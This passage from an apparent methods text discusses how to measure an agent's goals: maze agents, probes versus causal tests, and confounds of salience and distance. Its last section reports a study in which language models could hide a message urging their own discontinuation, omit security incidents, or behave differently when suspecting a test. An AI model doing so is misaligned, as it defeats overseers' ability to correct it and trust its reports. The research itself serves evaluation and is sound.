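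An agent trained only to walk through mazes can't report which way a ring faces, so experimenters can instead repeat the fifth check with the object at several sizes and contrasts to find where the agent starts to miss it. They should start with the training target, since they know the agent pursues it. If the agent reliably finds a six-pixel yellow line but not a three-pixel one, a three-pixel red line is too small for the test.

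### Visible, noticed and valued

An agent can ignore an object for three reasons. The object may not be visible. It may be visible but go unnoticed, meaning that it has no effect on the agent's processing or behaviour. Or the agent may notice it but place no value on it. Only the third reason is evidence about the agent's goal in the usual sense.

The red line could fail in any of the three ways. It wasn't visible in half of the original levels. In the repaired mazes it was visible, but an agent relying on the green channel wouldn't notice it. If an agent goes straight to a red line when the line is the only object, but goes past it to reach a gem, the agent has noticed the line and values it less than the gem.

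Some agents produce an explicit estimate of value. The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues had a critic, which predicts future reward and helps to train the policy. The experimenters compared its predictions for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The coin made no discernible difference, and the prediction was highest near the end of the level. This shows that the coin didn't add to the critic's estimate of value, but it doesn't show whether the network detected the coin. The critic's predictions also don't reliably indicate what the policy pursues. In the test where the character could pass through the end wall, the prediction was highest just before the wall, but the character ran through it and kept going.

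Two objects that an agent notices equally can still differ in salience, meaning that one attracts its learning or behaviour more strongly. Psychlab demonstrates this with the agent UNREAL, which had to point at one of two objects. The left-hand object earned 2 points and the right-hand one earned 1. The agent tended to learn to choose the left-hand object when both were the same size, but tended to settle on the right-hand one when that was larger.

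The researchers think this happens because of how image-processing networks learn. Such a network applies the same weights across the whole image and adds up the corrections to those weights from every position. A larger object produces larger corrections, so the agent learns about it sooner and may then rarely try the alternative.

### Six copies of a dish

Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately made the dish more salient. Their mouse receives a stack of 15 by 15 grids of zeros and ones instead of a picture, with separate grids for the walls, the mouse, the cheese and the dish. They included the dish's grid six times and the cheese's only once. The five extra copies contain no new information, so they don't make the dish any more visible.

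A simplified network shows why copies matter. Let the network's response to a square be the sum of its inputs there, each multiplied by a weight:

r = w_c x_c + w_1 x_1 + … + w_6 x_6,

where x_c is 1 if the square contains the cheese, and x_1 to x_6 are all 1 if it contains the dish. In most training levels the cheese and the dish share a square, so all seven inputs are 1 there and each training step changes all seven weights by the same amount. If the weights start at zero, the six dish weights together end up with six sevenths of the response and the cheese weight with one seventh. When the two objects later lie apart, the dish attracts the mouse six times as strongly as the cheese does. A real network is more complicated and starts from random weights, so its ratio will differ, but the bias runs in the same direction.

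Abdel Sadek and colleagues then varied the number of copies. With only one copy, all of their training methods were fairly robust to goal misgeneralization, even when levels with the cheese and dish apart were very rare in training. Extra copies made ordinary training significantly more likely to produce agents that pursued the dish. They had little effect on the methods that select high-regret levels for training, which still picked the rare levels with the objects apart about as often as before.

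Much of the misgeneralization in the dish maze under ordinary training was therefore due to the six copies. An agent that learned to pursue the dish because it was salient still has the dish as its goal. Salience is a confound when an edit changes it between training and testing, for example by making a recoloured gem brighter than any object the agent has seen before. Experimenters can check for this by swapping the two objects' brightness or size and seeing whether the agent still chooses the same object.

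### Reading a map out of a language model

In a grid written as text, every symbol is in the model's input, so visibility is rarely in doubt. It is harder to tell whether the model internally represents the goal's location. Arghal and colleagues investigated this with probes, the small classifiers described earlier.

Arghal and colleagues recorded GPT-OSS-20B's activity at the end of its instructions, just before it began to reason about its next move. A probe used this activity and the coordinates of one square to classify the square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or outside the grid. Repeating this for every square produced a decoded map, which they treat as the model's picture of the grid.

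The probe classified roughly 70% of squares correctly, and up to 75.7% on grids 11 squares wide. It labelled the true goal square as the goal in 83–99% of cases, depending on grid size, but often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Arghal and colleagues found that the square rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one, even on the largest grids. The model had evidently encoded roughly where the goal was, so it is unlikely to have made its mistakes because it missed the goal entirely.

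The quality of such a map also depends on the probe. A simpler probe, which could only compute weighted sums of the model's activity, classified 39.1% of squares correctly on the 11-wide grids. If Arghal and colleagues had used only this probe, they might have concluded that the model encoded little about the grid.

As mentioned earlier, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves were right on the decoded map, but this average hides a wide range:

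| Wall density | Moves right on the real grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | No wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The decoded maps account for most mistakes on grids with few walls, where even random moves are often right. In the densest mazes, where the model made most mistakes, the maps account for little more than a third.

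A more serious problem, shown in the middle columns, is that the model's moves fit the decoded map less well than the real grid at almost every density. If the model acted on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map at least as well as the real grid. On open grids, every move was right on the real grid, but 5.4% were wrong on the decoded map, so in those cases the model must have used better information than the probe recovered.

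Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing only the most likely square discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed for several likely positions of the agent and the goal, the maps fit more of the model's moves than the real grid did. But if a move counts as right whenever it suits any of these positions, adding positions can raise the score but never lower it. Repeating the test with the same number of random positions near the true ones would show how much of the improvement comes from the model's own map.

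### Readable but not used

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing. To find out whether the network uses it, experimenters have to change it and see whether the output changes.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and activity replacement to study a network that counts the objects in an image. The network divides the image into patches and processes them through 12 layers. In the last layers, a probe could predict the total count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy. But when Huang and Chang replaced the activity in one of these patches with activity from an image with a different number of objects, the network's answer didn't change. In the middle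 layers, the probe predicted the count poorly, yet replacing one patch's activity could change the answer from 1 to 2. Choosing patches by the probe's accuracy would therefore have led them to patches in the last layers that no longer affected the answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a less extreme result in a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, they studied a probe that uses the model's activity to detect whether a statement is true. They split that activity into thousands of features and removed small sets of them while the model answered true-or-false questions. Removing features that both the probe and the model's answers depended on changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The difference was smaller when they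 chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% compared with 8.5%). So the features that mattered mainly to the probe had some influence on the answers, but much less than their importance to the probe would suggest.

The decoded maps have the same weakness. In Arghal and colleagues' copying experiment, described earlier, copying all layers changed the model's move only at the grid's symbols or just before the model answered. The decoded maps came from a different point, just before the model began to reason. This is unsurprising, because a language model can look back at the grid's symbols at any time and doesn't have to rely on an earlier summary. After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, even though the model was then about to choose its move.

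A probe could find the goal's location in activity that has no effect on the model's moves, or miss it in activity that does affect them. An agent that uses an object's location doesn't necessarily value the object, since it also needs to know where a monster is to avoid it. Experimenters can test whether the agent values an object by placing it a few steps off the shortest route to another target and seeing whether the agent makes the detour.

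## What can be done when difficulty or visibility cannot be held constant?

Sometimes experimenters can't make two objects equally easy to reach or to see. In the small mazes with yellow gems and red lines, for example, grey backgrounds evened out the contrast, but many agents could no longer navigate well. In such cases, experimenters can randomise the unwanted difference so that it favours neither object on average. They can also vary it deliberately to see whether the agent's preference persists, or measure it and adjust for it statistically.

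### Placing objects at random

Brown and Young relied on randomisation. Their agents searched for coloured shapes in 8-by-8 mazes. The generator made each square a wall with 20% probability, started again if the walls cut off any open square, and put the agent and objects in random open squares. Brown and Young describe no further step to balance the distances, so in most mazes one object was probably nearer than the other.

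Placing the objects at random is fair over many mazes, because each object is equally likely to be nearer. On an open grid of that size, the difference between the agent's distances to two random squares averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 steps. Brown and Young ran 100 mazes for each pair of objects, so the standard error of the average difference is about 0.36 steps. Distance could therefore give either object only a slight overall advantage.

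The 24 test objects (six shapes in four colours) make 276 pairs, and each agent completed 27,600 runs, an average of 100 per pair. The main analysis covered 108 agents with different training histories. Twelve had learned to reach a single object, and the other 96 had learned to reach one object and then trained on a second.

The scores Brown and Young fitted to these choices also account for runs in which the agent reached neither object. They treated "neither" as a competitor with a score of zero and split each three-way result into three contests. Suppose an agent reaches the cross in 40% of runs, the ring in 20% and neither in 40%. The cross then beats the ring by 67% to 33% and draws with "neither", while the ring loses to "neither" by 33% to 67%. An object's score therefore reflects how reliably the agent reaches it, as well as how it compares with other objects.

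The agents' choices were far from erratic, since the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs. That figure excludes pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points, which is reasonable because a 10-point gap is only about one standard error with 100 runs.

But consistent choices don't have to come from a goal. An agent that always went to the more visible object would also choose consistently, because visibility, like preference, can rank objects. Random placement doesn't help, because it balances only what changes from maze to maze, and black objects and black walls are black in every maze. When Brown and Young averaged the scores for each feature over agents trained on objects with that feature, black came last. They explain that agents trained on black objects generalised by shape instead of colour, and poor contrast with the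 walls may be one reason.

Comparing agents with different training partly avoids this problem, because every agent sees the same objects drawn the same way. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Since the second agent found red objects readily, the first agent's choices can't be due to red being invisible in the image, though the first agent may still have failed to detect it.

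Brown and Young used these comparisons to study how goals build up during training. Agents that trained on a second object still valued features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, training on the second made the agent value that feature more, and it came to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. Swapping the order of the objects could significantly change what the agent ended up valuing.

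Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and testing in more mazes cannot average out the quirks of a single training run. They argue that many related training histories serve a similar purpose to multiple seeds. That is fair for general trends across agents, but it gives less support to claims about any one agent, such as the one trained on the red cross.

### What an average hides

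Two agents can have the same average but choose in completely different ways. In this invented example, both take a gem instead of a line on 60% of randomly generated levels.

| Position of the gem | Share of levels | Agent A takes the gem | Agent B takes the gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer than the line | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Equally far | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Farther than the line | 40% | 60% | 0% |
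| All levels | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Agent A has a mild preference for gems and ignores distance. Agent B goes to the nearest object and chooses the gem only to break ties. On levels where both objects are equally far away, A would look fairly indifferent, while B would seem to strongly prefer gems. Experimenters can avoid this confusion with little effort by recording the distance to each object on every level and reporting results by distance as well as overall. Sorting runs by these distances is safe because, unlike the number of steps walked, they are fixed before the agent moves.

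Averaging can also make a steady preference look weaker than it is. Suppose an agent takes the gem in 90% of runs at equal distance, or odds of 9 to 1. When the gem is nearer, the odds rise ninefold to 81 to 1, or 98.8% of runs. When it is farther away, they fall by the same factor to 1 to 1, or 50%. If each case makes up half of the levels, the average is 74.4%. A matched test would give 90%, and the two results might seem to conflict even though the agent's preference is the same.

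The average also depends on what the generator tends to produce. Two random squares on an open 8 by 8 grid are about five steps apart on average, so a preference measured there is weak evidence of what the agent would do if the gem were 30 steps away.

### Varying the conditions on purpose

Comparative psychologists faced a harder version of this problem when they compared learning in different species. In *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, Bitterman (1975) asks how anyone could make rats and fish equally hungry, or compare the appeal of food pellets to a rat with that of worms to a goldfish. He knew of no way to do it. Citing his own 1960 paper, he recommends instead varying the conditions systematically to see whether the difference between species persists.

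Bitterman's example concerns how long animals keep responding after the food stops. Rats that received food on a random half of their training trials usually persist longer than rats that received it every time. In African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, the reverse happened. A difference in hunger might have explained this, so the experimenters kept some fish moderately hungry and others much hungrier. At both levels, the fish that had received food every time persisted longer. He concludes that hunger probably doesn't explain the difference between the species. But two levels of hunger cover only a narrow range, and he adds that differences in the senses, the appeal of the reward and the effort of responding would need similar tests.

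Psychologists still use the method. Abramson (2023) teaches it in *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology* and points out that even an ant and a honey bee are hard to compare, because experimenters have to make the apparatus, stimuli, rewards and previous experience equivalent for both.

Systematic variation works the same way for artificial agents. Suppose experimenters don't know how large a red line must be to be as visible to an agent as a yellow gem. They can draw each object with 4, 8 and 16 pixels and test all nine combinations. If the agent still usually takes a 4-pixel gem over a 16-pixel line, the size of the line is a poor explanation for its choice. If it switches to the line, visibility or salience affects the choice, and the result at the original sizes is weak evidence about its goal.

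The range has to include conditions that favour the other object. If an agent relies on a colour channel in which the red line doesn't appear, enlarging the line won't make it visible to the agent, which will take the gem in all nine combinations. Experimenters should therefore also test the agent with the line alone at each size.

The main drawback is the number of combinations. Five conditions with four values each produce 1,024 kinds of level. Bitterman suggests sampling the combinations and concentrating on conditions already known to matter, but he warns that the sample may be too small to reveal the effect.

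He also points out that a missing effect means little if the effect is unreliable elsewhere. Rats that receive extra training on a choice between two stimuli sometimes learn the reverse choice faster. Most experiments with rats fail to find this effect, so its absence in two experiments with fish was not evidence that the species differ. Similarly, an agent's failure to collect a coin means little if capable reference agents usually miss that coin too.

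### Lengthening the route until the agent switches

Systematic variation can also measure how strong a preference is. Experimenters keep the line at a fixed distance and lengthen the route to the gem until the agent chooses each object equally often. The number of extra steps to the gem at that point is the switch point. In an invented example, the line is always 10 steps away, and the agent always reaches one of the two objects:

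| Extra steps to the gem | Agent takes the gem |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 8 | 73% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 16 | 27% |
| 20 | 12% |

The switch point is 12 steps. To convert this into a ratio of values, experimenters have to assume something about how the agent weighs distance. If each step multiplies a reward's value by γ, then at the switch point

V_gem · γ^12 = V_line, so V_gem / V_line = γ^(−12).

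With γ = 0.95, the discount factor Brown and Young used in training, the gem is worth 1.85 times as much as the line. With γ = 0.999, as in the cheese mazes, it is worth only 1.01 times as much. The trained network may not discount distance at the rate used in training, so it is safer to report the switch point in steps. Switch points can still be used to compare preferences. If the same agent, on otherwise similar levels, gives up the gem for a ring when reaching the gem takes only 5 extra steps, it probably values the ring more than the line.

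Longer routes also give an agent more chances to make mistakes, which can produce a false switch point. An agent that always heads for the gem, but has a 3% chance at each step of a mistake that ends the run, will reach a gem 23 steps away in 0.97^23, or about 50%, of runs. Experimenters who counted only arrivals at the gem would report a switch point of 13 extra steps, although the agent never headed for the line. Recording whether each run ends at the gem, the line or neither reveals the error, because the failed runs end at neither.

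Mistakes are harder to detect if they lead the agent to the line, since they then look like choices. Experimenters can check for this in two ways:

- They can lengthen both routes by the same number of steps. With constant discounting this leaves the ratio of values unchanged, but the agent has more opportunities to go wrong. If the gem's share falls anyway, mistakes are a likely reason.
- They can score the agent's first move at the fork where the routes separate. Mistakes further along the route can't affect that move, though the agent may still choose wrongly at the fork itself.

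Mistakes can affect even the move at the fork if training has made the agent less likely to take routes on which it often fails. Each extra step then reduces the gem's value through both discounting and the risk of failure. With γ = 0.95 and a 3% risk per step, a switch point of 12 implies the gem is worth (0.95 × 0.97)^(−12) = 2.67 times as much as the line, instead of 1.85 times. Two agents that value the objects equally can therefore have different switch points because one makes more mistakes.

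Some agents won't switch within the range tested. If an agent still takes the gem when reaching it requires 40 extra steps, the experimenters know only that its switch point is above 40. If another agent prefers the line even at equal distance, the experimenters can lengthen the route to the line instead.

Experimenters can lengthen the route to an object without moving it on the screen by adding walls that force a detour. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) shows two such mazes. The straight-line distances are the same in both, but the path to the cheese is longer in one, and there the agent is far less likely to go for the cheese. One pair of mazes can't establish a switch point, but it shows that path length and straight-line distance can be varied separately.

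### Adjusting for distance in ordinary mazes

Mini and colleagues used randomly generated mazes for their main analysis and adjusted statistically for distance. They studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese placed in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right of each maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

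Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes. They dropped those with cheese in the training region and those without a decision square, which is the fork where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the corner. This left 5,239 runs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of reaching the cheese as a weighted sum:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃.

Here x₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, x₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and x₃ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Each coefficient b estimates the effect of one distance with the other two held fixed.

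On mazes not used to fit it, the model correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. All three coefficients were negative (−1.405, −0.577 and −0.516), so the agent reached the cheese less often when any of these distances was greater. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different circumstances.

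The effect of the number of steps could come from mistakes on longer paths rather than from the agent's goals. In some mazes the agent reached neither the cheese nor the corner, and the regression counts those runs, like runs that ended in the corner, as failures to reach the cheese. Straight-line distance is more informative because, once the number of steps is fixed, cheese that is farther away in a straight line takes no longer to reach. Mini and colleagues therefore infer that seeing cheese nearby makes the agent more likely to pursue it.

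This inference depends on separating distances that usually rise and fall together. Two of the distances they measured had a correlation of 0.886. A regression can learn the separate effects of two such distances only from mazes where they diverge, and there may be few of these. Statisticians measure the problem with the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of a predictor's variation that the other predictors account for. When Mini and colleagues included six distances, two had a VIF of about 108, which means an R² of 0.99. The standard errors of their coefficients were about 10 times larger than they would have been without the correlations. This is hardly surprising, as one was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner square and the other was the distance to the region around it.

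Correlations this strong can reverse a coefficient's sign. When Mini and colleagues used the number of steps from the cheese to the corner as the only predictor, its coefficient was negative, as expected. When they included all six distances, it was +1.142, as if a longer path made the agent more likely to go to the cheese.

Mini and colleagues kept the three distances whose signs, they report, never changed over 2,000 random splits of the data. But the coefficient they print for x₃ does change sign, from +0.523 in the model with six distances to −0.516 in the model with three. One of these may be a misprint. If neither is, whether nearby cheese appears to attract the agent depends on which other distances are in the model.

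Other results also make x₃ the least certain of the three. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression for 13 networks, including the original, that had trained with cheese in corner regions of different sizes. The coefficients of x₁ and x₂ were negative for all 13. The coefficient of x₃ was negative for nine, zero for three and positive for one. Leaving x₁ out of the original model reduced its accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%. Leaving out x₂ reduced it only to 81.9%, and leaving out x₃ only to 81.7%, probably because x₂ and x₃ provide much of the same information. The evidence is therefore strong that cheese far from the training region attracts the agent less, fairly strong that path length matters, and weaker that straight-line distance does. Mini and colleagues are also more cautious about straight-line distance, and they warn against relying on the sizes of the coefficients.

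More mazes from the same generator would make the estimates more precise, but mazes built to make the distances less correlated would improve precision much faster. For example, experimenters could include winding routes to nearby cheese as often as to distant cheese.

Adjustment also works only where the conditions being compared overlap in difficulty or visibility. If every moved coin is 10 to 20 steps from the start and every unmoved coin is 40 to 60 steps away, no moved coin can be compared with an unmoved one at the same distance. A regression will still give an estimate of the effect of moving the coin "at equal distance", but only by extending a trend across the gap between 20 and 40 steps, where there is no data. It can also adjust only for what the experimenters measured. If moved coins are more often on ledges and nobody recorded the ledges, part of the ledges' effect will look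 like an effect of position.

### Twelve factors at once in language models

Experimenters can keep factors from being correlated by setting each one independently at random. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this with 23 language models, the newest of which, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, have since been superseded. They built 11 simulated settings, mostly office tasks, in which a model could do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that chooses which messages a chief executive sees could hide a message recommending that the assistant be discontinued.

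Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, such as whether the model's goal conflicted with what the humans wanted and whether the model faced replacement. The other six included the amount of irrelevant text, the date and the instructions on how to reason. The factors can be combined in about 7.4 million ways, so the researchers sampled the combinations, much as Bitterman suggested. They collected 628,653 runs, and language models judged whether each contained the unsanctioned behaviour.

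They then fitted a logistic regression with a separate effect for each value of each factor and reported the effects as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means roughly a rise from 5% to 10%, or from 33% to 50%. The regression assumes that a factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. For example, if irrelevant text mattered only when the model was under threat, the regression would show a smaller effect averaged over runs with and without a threat.

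The largest effects came from stating a goal, creating a goal conflict, warning the model against behaviour that humans would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. Goal statements and goal conflicts increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the cases where they had a clear effect. This pattern was consistent across models and settings, so a quirk of one setting is unlikely to explain it. Bitterman looked for similar consistency across levels of hunger. Overall, strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal amounts of the behaviour.

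Independent sampling keeps the effect of one factor from being mistaken for another's. It doesn't show why a factor has an effect, and several of the 12 may also change how difficult the task is or how easily the model notices something:

| Factor | Possible side effect |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | The important message is harder to find. |
| Reasoning instructions | The model does the task more or less carefully. |
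| Goal conflict | The right response to a request is less clear. |
| Whether the action would work | The model may not notice a subtle cue. |
| Date and names of formatting tags | There is little reason to expect any. |

The date and the tag names are useful as sham edits because they change the text without changing the task. The tag names had very small effects, which suggests that the models weren't reacting strongly to just any change. One tag did have a small effect on the most capable models, possibly because they had learned to associate it with safety tests, where it often appears.

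Difficulty matters here because in several settings the unsanctioned behaviour is an omission, such as failing to report a security incident or to flag a wrong automated decision. A model that overlooked the problem would get the same score as one that concealed it. More irrelevant text increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, had almost no effect on Google's and gave mixed results for OpenAI's. Added difficulty alone would probably have increased omissions in all of them, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A useful control would be an equally serious incident in which the AI has no stake. If extra text made the models miss that incident just as often, the added omissions would probably be due to difficulty.

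Introducing a goal conflict can also change what a sensible assistant would do. In one setting, a user asked the model to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but often didn't when there was one. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the models often asked the user for clarification instead, and the conflict may have given them a better reason to ask. If so, the result isn't evidence of a hidden goal.

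Whether an action would work had only a small effect on the models' unsanctioned behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences didn't strongly drive that behaviour. But they note that the cues about whether an action would work were often subtler than the threats and goal conflicts, which often took up several paragraphs, and that they don't know whether the models believed what the setting was meant to convey. The models may have missed the cue, like an agent that can't see a three-pixel line. Experimenters could check by giving the same text to fresh copies of the model and asking whether the action would succeed.

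Goal conflicts and threats also changed the odds that the Claude 4.5 models would remark that they might be in a test, by up to a factor of two. A model that suspects a test may behave differently, so experimenters should record such remarks, though a model can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against a bias from how they designed their settings. The first versions typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they revised them until some appeared. If they had revised only versions that threatened the model, they would have tended to keep one in which the behaviour happened to be common. Removing the threat would then probably have reduced the behaviour even if the threat had no effect. To avoid this, they tested each revision on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. Experimenters who redesign a maze until an agent misses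 the moved coin create the same bias. They can reduce it by revising the maze with the coin in both moved and unmoved positions, then running the final comparison on new levels.
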